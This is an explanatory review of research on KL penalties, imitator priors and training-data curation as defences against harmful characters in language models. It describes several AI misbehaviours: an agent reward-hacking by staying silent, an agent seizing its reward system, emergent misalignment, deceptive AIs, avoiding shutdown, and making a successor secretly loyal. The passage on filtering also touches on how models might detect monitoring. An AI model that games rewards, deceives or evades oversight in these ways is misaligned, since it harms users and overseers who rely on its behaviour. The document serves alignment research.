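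The theorem applies when something happens that has never happened before. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a new event that is simple to describe, such as the first conversation dated 2040.
2. Take any program that predicts the adviser. Write another program that makes the same predictions until the event, and after it predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible score.
3. The new program is longer only by the code needed to recognize the event, compute the score and search for a policy that reaches a given target. If this takes Δ extra bits, the new program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
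4. Both programs have made identical predictions about everything so far, so the past data can't change the ratio between their weights.
5. When the event occurs, programs that predict high-scoring behaviour therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight. An optimizer can switch to that behaviour at a KL divergence of at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69 nats for each extra bit.

(The published theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

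The last step uses the same log(1/w) bound on KL divergence that applies to any lasting character. The swindler in the inheritance letter had a weight because swindlers write letters, but nobody in the data ever acted like the character in this proof. This character still has a weight because the data can't rule out that the adviser would have changed in 2040. If recognizing the event and pursuing the score took only 20 extra bits, the character's weight would be at least about one in a million, and switching to it would take at most 13.9 nats.

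More training data helps very little, because the bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. Data matters only because it uses up the simple events, so the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the last month of your life with the simplest new event in your second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, so it eventually falls behind even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. They mention a practical parallel in self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

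How worrying the theorem is depends heavily on the size of Δ, which the theorem doesn't specify. Part of Δ is a constant that covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. Cohen and colleagues call this constant small, but a small program can correspond to a large KL divergence. If the extra code took 200 characters of 8 bits each, Δ would be 1,600 bits and the bound would be about 1,100 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a limit of 10 or 20 nats could prevent the switch.

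But the theorem's limit covers the agent's whole lifetime. A limit of 10 nats per conversation allows a total of 1,100 nats over 110 conversations. The result is therefore more troubling for an agent that works for months with one continuous memory than for a chatbot that starts each conversation fresh.

The theorem also guarantees only that a nearly optimal policy is available, not that it is harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the highest reward forever by taking control of the system that issues its rewards and stopping humans from interfering. For a system that only summarizes news articles, the highest-scoring behaviour might be silly rather than harmful.

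### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available base model. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines and the base model wrote the student's. A small classifier rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The base model was also the agent's anchor.

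Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty for each token. Once the agent found a strategy that scored well enough, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn. They therefore built the limit into the agent's network, so that its KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set budget. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because its agent had learned much less than the others.

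With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing as the teacher. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Because the agent collected a reward for every reply, many empty replies could earn more in total than a few cheerful ones. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for even more replies.

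Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After a few silent turns, the base model gave a high probability to more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. This matches the log(1/w) argument for a lasting character. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or ensure silence every time, but it still used almost all of the 10 nats trying to establish the pattern and partly succeeded.

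Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversations without increasing the total budget, which reduced the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A longer conversation leaves more text after the switch, so a lower average per token doesn't necessarily keep the agent closer to normal behaviour.

They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare transcripts in pairs. The figures below show how often it preferred the more heavily optimized agent.

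| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15% | 29% |
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11% | 4% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 18% | 14% |

The agents became worse and much simpler teachers, even though they stayed within their budgets. Cohen and colleagues suggest this helps explain why optimizing a stand-in score can go wrong even at moderate KL divergence.

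They also claim that the agent moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the base model must have overestimated how often teachers behave this way.

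That seems likely, but nobody counted. The web contains many damaged transcripts with missing lines, and a model could have learned from them that one empty turn tends to follow another. Base models also often get stuck repeating themselves, so the silence may come more from that general tendency than from caution about what a teacher might do.

The experiment also doesn't test the whole theorem, which relies on optimal behaviour having a short description. The teacher's silence was probably close to optimal for this reward, but silence is simple whether or not it's optimal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't verify this step, and that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the failure they fear. Deceiving someone over a long conversation is more harmful than staying silent, but it also takes many specific choices, so it isn't obvious that a model would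 adopt it as easily.

### Imitators that are too confident

Solomonoff induction can't be run on any computer because it considers infinitely many programs. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary of systems that reason increasingly carefully. That is reasonable, but it is still unclear how well current systems fit that description.

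Some learned imitators have the opposite fault. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks that imitated experts at simulated tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Each network predicted a bell curve over possible movements, with a wider curve meaning more uncertainty. The curve became extremely narrow in positions unlike any in the demonstrations, where it should have become wider.

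This makes the KL limit too strict. If the imitator's and optimizer's curves have the same width and their centres are one unit apart, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats when the width is one unit and 50 nats when it is a tenth of a unit. When the curves are that narrow, the penalty pulls the optimizer strongly towards the imitator's prediction, even if it is a poor guess. Rudner and colleagues found that training became slow and unstable, and that it improved greatly when they used an imitator that became less certain in unfamiliar positions.

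Their remedy makes the imitator more like the cautious one in the theorem. Better-calibrated uncertainty helps an optimizer learn, but it also gives the optimizer more freedom in new situations, where a safety limit matters most. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation if they plan to optimize against the imitator.

Rudner and colleagues' result may not apply to language models, because they give a probability to each possible next token rather than predicting a bell curve. Mixtral readily continued a silence, which suggests that language models can produce behaviour that few people would show, but this is only one case.

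### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator as the anchor, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all the explanations that fit the data. Their "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a human for help.

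Suppose that three explanations fit the bank adviser's record, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. (The figures are again invented.)

| Next action | First explanation (60%) | Second (30%) | Third (10%) | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a savings account | 70% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Suggest an index fund | 30% | 40% | 40% | 34% | 30% |
| Ask for the password | 0 | 0 | 10% | 1% | 0 |
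| Ask a human for help | – | – | – | – | 20% |

An optimizer anchored to the average could ask for the password every time at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, but one anchored to the pessimistic imitator could never ask for it.

As long as the right explanation is among those considered, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real adviser would. The optimizer's divergence from the adviser therefore can't exceed its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator to 10 nats also limits its divergence from the adviser to 10 nats. This fixes the gap in the bank's original scheme. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing a rule against what the demonstrator would never do with a rule against what the demonstrator might never do.

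A setting called α determines which explanations count as plausible. The imitator keeps an explanation if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that explanation and all explanations with more weight. For a 99% chance that the correct explanation is always kept, α must be smaller than 1% of the weight that explanation had before any data arrived. If that weight was one in a million, α must be below one in 100 million. The imitator must then consider many unlikely explanations, any one of which can block an action, so it may need to ask for help very often at first.

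The requests become rarer. The cubes of the probability of asking at each step add up to a finite total, so that probability can exceed 10%, for example, on only a finite number of steps. That number may still be too large for a business to tolerate, and someone still has to be available whenever a new situation arises.

Nobody can currently build this imitator, because tracking every plausible explanation takes far too much computation. No leading language model works anything like this. A group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks could miss the same important explanation. They also expect any limit of this kind to hold back a system that could otherwise far exceed human ability.

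Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would solve only part of the problem with a language model's prior. It would prevent an optimizer from exploiting the imitator's ignorance about the demonstrators, but the proposal works only if the demonstrators never do what designers want to prevent. If the demonstrators are the people who write on the public internet, some of them do write fraudulent letters. The correct explanation of the data then includes these swindlers, and the imitator has no reason to reduce their probability to zero. If a swindler's true weight were 1 in 10,000 and every plausible explanation agreed on that weight, an optimizer could still make the swindler take over with a KL divergence of about 9 nats.

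### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. It provides a more practical test of whether a KL penalty can restrain a harmful character. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) considers companies that let customers fine-tune their models and want to prevent broad misbehaviour without stopping customers from teaching the models new things.

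They fine-tuned two assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on insecure code or subtly harmful advice about law, medicine or security. In some runs, they added a penalty for KL divergence from the original assistant. They then asked the models questions unrelated to the training and counted the misaligned replies.

| Training data | 7B, no penalty | 7B, with penalty | 32B, no penalty | 32B, with penalty |
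|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Harmful legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 40.8% | 5.8% |
| Harmful medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| Harmful security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 40.8% | 2.9% |

The penalty reduced misaligned replies by at least 85% in every case. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large and consistent. The penalty also made the 7B model more coherent. After training on legal advice, for example, 23% of its general replies were incoherent without the penalty and 2% with it.

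This success is slightly surprising because Kaczér and colleagues measured the divergence only on the training examples, which doesn't directly limit changes in answers to other questions. It probably worked because one change in the network produces bad answers to both medical and other questions, so resisting the change on medical questions also resists it elsewhere. If so, the penalty would protect less against a character who behaved normally on all the training examples and badly only on other prompts.

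The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. In the following figures for the 7B model, "narrow" means misaligned replies on the subject of the training data, which show how much the model learned from that data. "General" means misaligned replies to the unrelated questions.

| Penalty weight | Code: general | Code: narrow | Medicine: general | Medicine: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
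| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.5% | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.04% | 5.7% | 0% | 0.8% |

For insecure code, a penalty weight of 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment and hardly affected the narrow behaviour. For medicine, the same weight left about half of the general misalignment, and stronger penalties also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The penalty worked even less well for legal advice, where the model still gave misaligned general replies 18% of the time at a weight of 0.03 and lost more than half of the narrow behaviour at 0.1.

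The KL penalty that keeps a model from learning bad medical advice can also keep it from learning something useful. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in which the symbols had changed meaning. When plus and times swap places, for instance, 4 + 2 equals 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7B model solved between 30% and 38% of problems in the three versions with swapped symbols. With the KL penalty, it solved at most 1%, no better than before training. The original model assigns a very high probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so each correct answer under the new rules incurs a large penalty.

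The penalty did less harm on more realistic tasks. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, it raised the model's score from 42% to 45%. In a separate test, a smaller Qwen model learned school mathematics through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a penalty weight of 0.1, but fell to 61% with a weight of 1.0. A moderate penalty therefore seems to let a model acquire new knowledge, but not new rules that contradict what it firmly expects.

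Mixing ordinary harmless examples into the training data was a better defence than a KL penalty in these experiments. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. With 5% extra data, general misalignment in the 7B model fell to 1.5% or less for all four subjects, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour almost fully. However, it gave incoherent replies more often than with the KL penalty, and in the 32B model the same amount of data left 4% to 8% of general replies misaligned for the three kinds of advice.

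Another defence penalized changes in the model's internal activity, and it had almost no effect at any strength tested. So a penalty that holds a model near its starting point works only if it covers the changes that produce the misbehaviour.

### What happens when the penalty stops

Training can produce a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared this narrow solution with general misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the paper found that a model can become generally misaligned with smaller changes to its parameters, and that the result is more stable. A KL penalty suppressed general misalignment, but the misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty.

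The mixture formula predicts something similar. In the earlier example about car advice, the prior gave the saboteur much more weight than the character who gave bad advice only about cars. A penalty that covers other subjects can reduce the saboteur's weight, because only he changes the answers there. Once the penalty stops, the narrow character again fits the training data no better than the saboteur, and the prior favours the saboteur. This is only an analogy, since Soligo and colleagues measured the size of parameter changes, not the weights of characters.

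A KL penalty in one round of training therefore doesn't protect a model in the next. A company that controls all fine-tuning of its model could apply the penalty every time, but once it publishes the parameters, anyone can train the model further without the penalty.

### A trait hidden in numbers

KL penalties can also reduce a bad trait when the training data contains nothing visibly bad. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how one model passes a trait to another through apparently meaningless data. They instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be malicious and had it write number sequences. They removed any visible traces of the instruction, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The fresh copy gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 29.6% of the time, up from 0% before training.

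Liu and colleagues then repeated the training with KL penalties of different strengths. Each figure is an average over three runs, and accuracy is measured on the number sequences in the training data.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, weight 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
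| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Limit on the malicious trait only | 6.5% | 99.9% |

As the penalty increased from its weakest to its strongest setting, misaligned answers fell from 26% to 4%, and the drop in accuracy grew from 0.7 to 12.3 percentage points. This drop may matter less than it seems, because reproducing a malicious model's number sequences isn't a useful skill. But it shows again that the penalty limits wanted changes as well as unwanted ones.

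The last row shows Liu and colleagues' own method. They built a fixed set of test questions with candidate answers, and used the model's probabilities for those answers to measure how far it had moved towards the malicious trait. Training penalized the model only when this measure left a narrow band around its original value. The method reduced misaligned answers about as much as a strong KL penalty, without that penalty's loss of accuracy. Its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so exactly how it compares with the KL penalties is uncertain.

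A targeted limit works only for a trait that developers think to measure. Liu and colleagues list unknown traits, badly chosen test questions and longer training among the open problems. They also report that BLOCK-EM, which kept a fixed set of harmful features from strengthening, suppressed misalignment in short runs, but that the misbehaviour later returned, apparently through other features. A KL penalty needs no description of the harmful character, which helps if the character is a pretender whom nobody has identified, but only because the penalty restricts other changes in the model's behaviour too.

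### The choice of anchor

Kaczér and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both anchored their models to assistants with safety training. Kaczér and colleagues state that they presume the original model to be aligned. Before fine-tuning, their 7B assistant gave misaligned replies to their general questions 0.08% of the time. A model that always gave misaligned replies would diverge from that assistant by an average of at least 7.1 nats per reply. If a raw pretrained model gave such replies 5% of the time (an invented figure), the minimum divergence from it would be only 3 nats.

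These results show that a KL penalty can preserve good behaviour that an anchor already has, but not that anchoring to a base model would keep its harmful characters rare. A strong penalty towards a base model would keep all its characters, including the harmful ones, at their original rates. The silent teacher is the closer test of anchoring to a base model, since its anchor was a raw pretrained model. In that test, the optimizer found unusual behaviour within the KL limit.

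The defences also faced an easier test than the one Cohen and colleagues have in mind. The models were copying a fixed set of examples, and no optimiser was searching for a high-scoring policy that the penalty would fail to prevent. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to see whether a penalty slowed the learning of mathematics. Neither set of results shows how large a KL budget would be safe, because a penalty weight sets the penalty per nat of divergence and doesn't cap the total.

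Developers might not use a KL penalty at all. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every leading language model was trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. Published recipes from 2025 no longer fit that description. DeepSeek's recipe for its R1 reasoning model included a KL penalty, but DAPO, a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from the initial model. The companies with the most capable closed models publish too little about their training to show whether they use a KL penalty in 2026.

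## Can harmful characters be removed from the prior or kept out by conditioning?

A KL limit keeps a model close to its anchor, whatever the anchor contains, so developers may do better to improve the anchor. They can change the text that the base model learns from, or leave the model unchanged and give it contexts in which harmful characters are unlikely. Adding stories of well-behaved AIs to the training text has worked much better than deleting stories of bad ones. But the best-measured improvement is a factor of about five, which helps a good deal against a quantilizer but very little against an optimizer allowed 10 nats of KL divergence.

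### Changing how the training text portrays AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained four language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and differed only in their training data about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text after removing the roughly 9% of documents that a keyword list had flagged for discussing AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. These documents described AIs behaving badly for one model and AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for the other.

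The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. The bad option, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would always help an AI achieve almost any goal. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to them. The figures below show how often each model chose the bad option before any assistant training.

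| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples reduced the rate of bad choices by a factor of five to seven, and filtering reduced it by less than half. These rates are not prior weights, though. A model picking at random would choose the bad option half the time, so 45% may reflect a lot of guessing rather than a prior in which 45% of AIs are treacherous. The good examples may also have worked partly by teaching the model which of the two options an AI is supposed to pick.

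The difference remained after both models received the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the safety examples in the assistant training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, not AIs that seek power. Including more examples about such AIs might have closed some of the gap.

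The extra documents lowered average accuracy on seven standard tests of ability from 49% to 45% when they appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. The score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%, while the score on a test of following instructions didn't change. Training each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind and can't say how much of this is chance.

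Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training was nearly as good for safety as including them throughout. After assistant training, models given the examples late chose the bad option 15% of the time, compared with 13% for models trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore add such text to an existing base model. But the good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

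### What filtering can remove

Filtering works well when the target is knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training text of models of the same size. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents. The stricter filter deleted all of them, and a milder one used a small classifier to restore harmless documents to the last stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. They also resisted learning the removed knowledge during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

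When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could still answer questions that required dangerous knowledge, and they answered them well.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well on tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular facts. They cite 2025 work by Maini and colleagues and by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of their training data and then gave their models safety training. Some hostile prompts worked better on the filtered models than on unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also ran further tests on Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

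A deceptive character seems closer to a tendency than to a body of knowledge. A model can learn what lying involves from any text in which people hold false beliefs and want things from each other. A user can also describe a villain in the prompt, just as the testers supplied the passage on biology. Harmful traits can even come from text that no filter would flag, such as the number sequences written by a malicious model in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Tice and colleagues' filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI and still chose the bad option in 22% to 31% of cases.

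Filtering may even make a bad tendency harder to correct. The model that had read extra stories about bad AIs started out slightly worse than the ordinary model, but after assistant training it chose the bad option less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. If a model clearly distinguishes the treacherous AI from other characters, training could suppress that character without disturbing the rest. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one model of each kind. However, when Tice and colleagues added stories about bad AIs late in training, the models were worse after assistant training.

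Filters also delete useful discussion. A keyword list can't distinguish a story that celebrates a rogue AI from a paper on how to stop one, and a model trained without either would be a poor assistant for safety research. Many of the documents that helped most in *Alignment Pretraining* showed an AI considering a bad action and deciding against it, and a filter for misbehaviour would probably delete them.

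The case for removing technical details of how developers monitor their models is stronger. Such details could help a model work out when somebody is reading its reasoning, and they are the kind of precise knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed successfully. Tice and colleagues suggest adding good examples and filtering out only especially harmful material. It is less clear that text about villains in general should be removed. Vetter and colleagues traced harmful features to such text, but they didn't have enough compute to test what happens when it is removed.

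The LessWrong post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* criticizes adding good examples, arguing that a very capable model might recognize the stories as planted by its developers and become a paranoid character who deeply mistrusts them. The post calls this speculative. A reply objects that the model would need to understand its own situation while it was still training on the stories, or else remember them in rich detail later. The reply finds the second plausible, but adds that such a model would probably have trained on plenty of other synthetic documents by then. Experiments on small models can't settle this, because those models are too weak to notice that the stories were planted.

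### Writing the assistant into the training text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, an early report on LessWrong, Minder, Jiao and colleagues tried to install one good character without removing the others. They inserted a short first-person comment into each of 10 million pretraining documents, half of them harmful. Each comment assessed the document against a written list of values, explaining what was wrong with a harmful document or good about a harmless one. The special token that marks the assistant's turn in a chat came just before each comment. The model therefore learned how the assistant judges texts such as scams while it was still learning what those texts are like.

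After assistant training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the comments complied with 1.7% of adversarial requests for harmful content, compared with about 4.6% for a model trained without them. Filtering harmful documents out of the comparison model's training text made it no safer and perhaps slightly less safe. Minder and colleagues also found that training on the comments alone, with the harmful documents present only as context, worked less well than training on both. This again suggests that a model benefits from learning the bad behaviour together with the objection to it.

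The improvement disappeared when assistant training used a different token to mark the assistant's turn, and the model was then no safer than one that had never seen the comments. The comments seem to have changed which character speaks after a particular token, lowering the prior weight of harmful characters there and leaving it roughly unchanged in other contexts. Minder and colleagues likewise describe the installed character as still one among many. It was also unusually easy to remove. When they deleted the direction in each model's internal activity associated with refusing requests, the model with this character lost more of its safety than any other they compared.

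The full paper, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), reports results for models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens. The models followed the listed values better and made fewer misaligned choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, and the benefit of starting at the first token grew with the amount of pretraining. Comments added only at the end of pretraining had weaker effects and didn't change which values the model prioritized. This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' success with the last 1% of training, but the two teams used different texts and tests. It may be easier to teach a model late in training how AIs behave than to change what it values.

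### How easily later training undoes the change

Developers often add such text in midtraining, a stage between the main pretraining and assistant training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues argued for this and found that documents about a model's intended values can shape what it later learns from examples that fit more than one motive. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tried the same approach on models of up to 110 billion parameters and tested how much disturbance it could withstand.

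Baines and colleagues had models play a dispatcher who picks a ship for a trading run, either by following a charter of fair rules or by maximizing profit. One model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit always pointed to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that put profit first, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on stories of profit-seekers went from choosing profit 92% of the time to 46%.

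This is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well and so gave no evidence for either. Every informative example favoured profit. Suppose midtraining had made the charter-follower a million times as likely as the profit-seeker, and each conflicting decision was 100 times as likely to come from the profit-seeker. After three such decisions, the two characters would be equally likely. Curated text can determine which character a model becomes when later training gives no evidence either way, but a little contrary evidence can outweigh it.

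The model that had switched to profit still explained and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

When Baines and colleagues trained a model by having it copy ambiguous examples, midtraining on the charter raised its rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control. When they instead used reinforcement learning, which learns from a score, on the same kind of ambiguous decisions without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and the models mostly chose profit. Models that did write out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose profit.

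The effects of midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that the later examples never demonstrated. In one model, obedience to two such rules rose from 19% to 53%, and in another from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues tested public methods and caution that companies may use better ones.

### How much a lower prior weight helps

The benefit of making a character rarer depends heavily on which limit the optimizer works under. The table shows the prior weight of 1 in 10,000 used earlier, followed by weights five times and a thousand times smaller. The fivefold reduction is roughly the improvement that good examples brought in Tice and colleagues' test. Each entry is the largest share of the output that the character could have under that limit.

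| Prior weight | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best of 1,000 | KL budget of 4.6 nats | KL budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 57% | 100% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 49% | 94% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 32% | 66% |

A quantilizer caps a character's share of the output at w/q, so reducing the character's prior weight w lowers the cap by the same factor. Best-of-N behaves almost the same way. Under a KL budget, only the logarithm of w matters. Making a character five times rarer adds 1.6 nats to the KL divergence needed to switch to it, and making it a thousand times rarer adds 6.9. To guarantee that a character stays below 1% of the output under a budget of 10 nats, its prior weight would have to be below 10^-430. No change to the training text could achieve that. If weights roughly follow the training text, a filter that caught 99% of the relevant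 documents would make the character about 100 times rarer.

The effect of a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient falls in between. Making the character five times rarer in the prior makes its final odds five times lower. If it would otherwise have produced half of the output at the optimum, it would produce 17% instead.

These are all worst cases. If a character has no effect on the score, making it five times rarer in the prior also makes it five times rarer in the output under any of these limits. So curating the training text is worthwhile even for a developer who relies on a KL budget, but it can't make a badly chosen budget safe.

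### Choosing prompts with trustworthy authors

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, relies on the choice of prompt instead of retraining the model. If a language model predicts what text would follow a prompt, its users should look for prompts whose most likely author is both capable and trustworthy, such as a header with the name of a careful human scientist. This can lower a character's weight far more than filtering does. If honest scientists are a thousand times as likely as swindlers to write a certain prompt, using that prompt makes swindlers a thousand times rarer relative to honest scientists.

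A prompt can include a header that suggests a scientist wrote the text, but it can't guarantee that one did. An impostor could write the same header, and if impostors write it as often as scientists do, including it doesn't reduce their weight relative to the scientists. Conditioning therefore works best against characters whose writing would reveal what they are.

Asking for great ability creates another problem, because great ability is evidence about who the author is. Suppose that 99.8% of a medical paper's possible authors are human, 0.1% are honest AIs and 0.1% are deceptive AIs. The numbers in this example are made up to show the pattern.

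| What the prompt implies about the paper | Chance from a human | Chance from either kind of AI | Deceptive AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is good | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.5% |
| It is the best of the year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 8% |
| It is beyond any human | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 50% |

Jermyn reached a similar conclusion about drawing many samples and keeping the best. Here the request alone has raised the deceptive AI's weight, before any selection, and as with any prompt, none of that increase counts against a KL budget. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 then started from the weights in the second row, the upper bound on the deceptive AI's weight would be over 80%.

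One response is to ask only for work that a human could plausibly have done. Hubinger and colleagues also consider prompts that imply a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, for instance by giving the document an early date. Both options limit what the model can be used for.

In the last row, the deceptive AI's weight stops at 50% because half of the AIs in the example are deceptive. If training text about well-behaved AIs made honest AIs nine times as common as deceptive ones, the weight would stop at 10%, however much ability the prompt required. Such text may therefore be most valuable when conditioning on a human author fails.

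### Giving bad examples an innocent explanation

Conditioning can also protect a model during training. In 2025, Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues proposed inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompt. If the prompt asks for bad advice about cars, an obliging and otherwise decent assistant would give it too, so the examples are weaker evidence of a saboteur. Developers remove the request after training and hope that the bad behaviour disappears too.

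In the earlier example about car advice, the saboteur started with a weight of 1 in 10,000, and each wrong answer multiplied his odds against the careful adviser by 100. If the prompt requests wrong answers and the careful adviser complies nine times in ten, each example multiplies the saboteur's odds by only about 1.1. His weight is 0.03% after ten examples, but it reaches 79% after 100, because he complies slightly more reliably than the adviser does. If real training worked exactly like this, an inoculation prompt would have to make the adviser almost as likely as the saboteur to give wrong answers in order to keep the saboteur's weight low through thousands of examples.

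Conditioning seems to work better than that in real models, at least sometimes. Describing cheating as acceptable seems to have prevented the broader misalignment in Jose and Stastny's experiment, though Golechha and colleagues found no such benefit. Tice and colleagues count inoculation prompting among the best existing defences against emergent misalignment, which their own good examples failed to prevent.

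Inoculation stops fine-tuning from raising a harmful character's weight, but it doesn't lower the weight the character already has in the pretrained model. Its value for an anchored optimizer is therefore that it produces a cleaner anchor for later training. A KL penalty applied during the inoculated training itself does little to stop the model from learning the bad behaviour, because the reference model already gives that behaviour a fairly high probability when the prompt requests it. Inoculation then depends entirely on the model treating the behaviour as something to do only on request. The developer must also know what to request, so inoculation can't be used against a fault that nobody has noticed in the training data.
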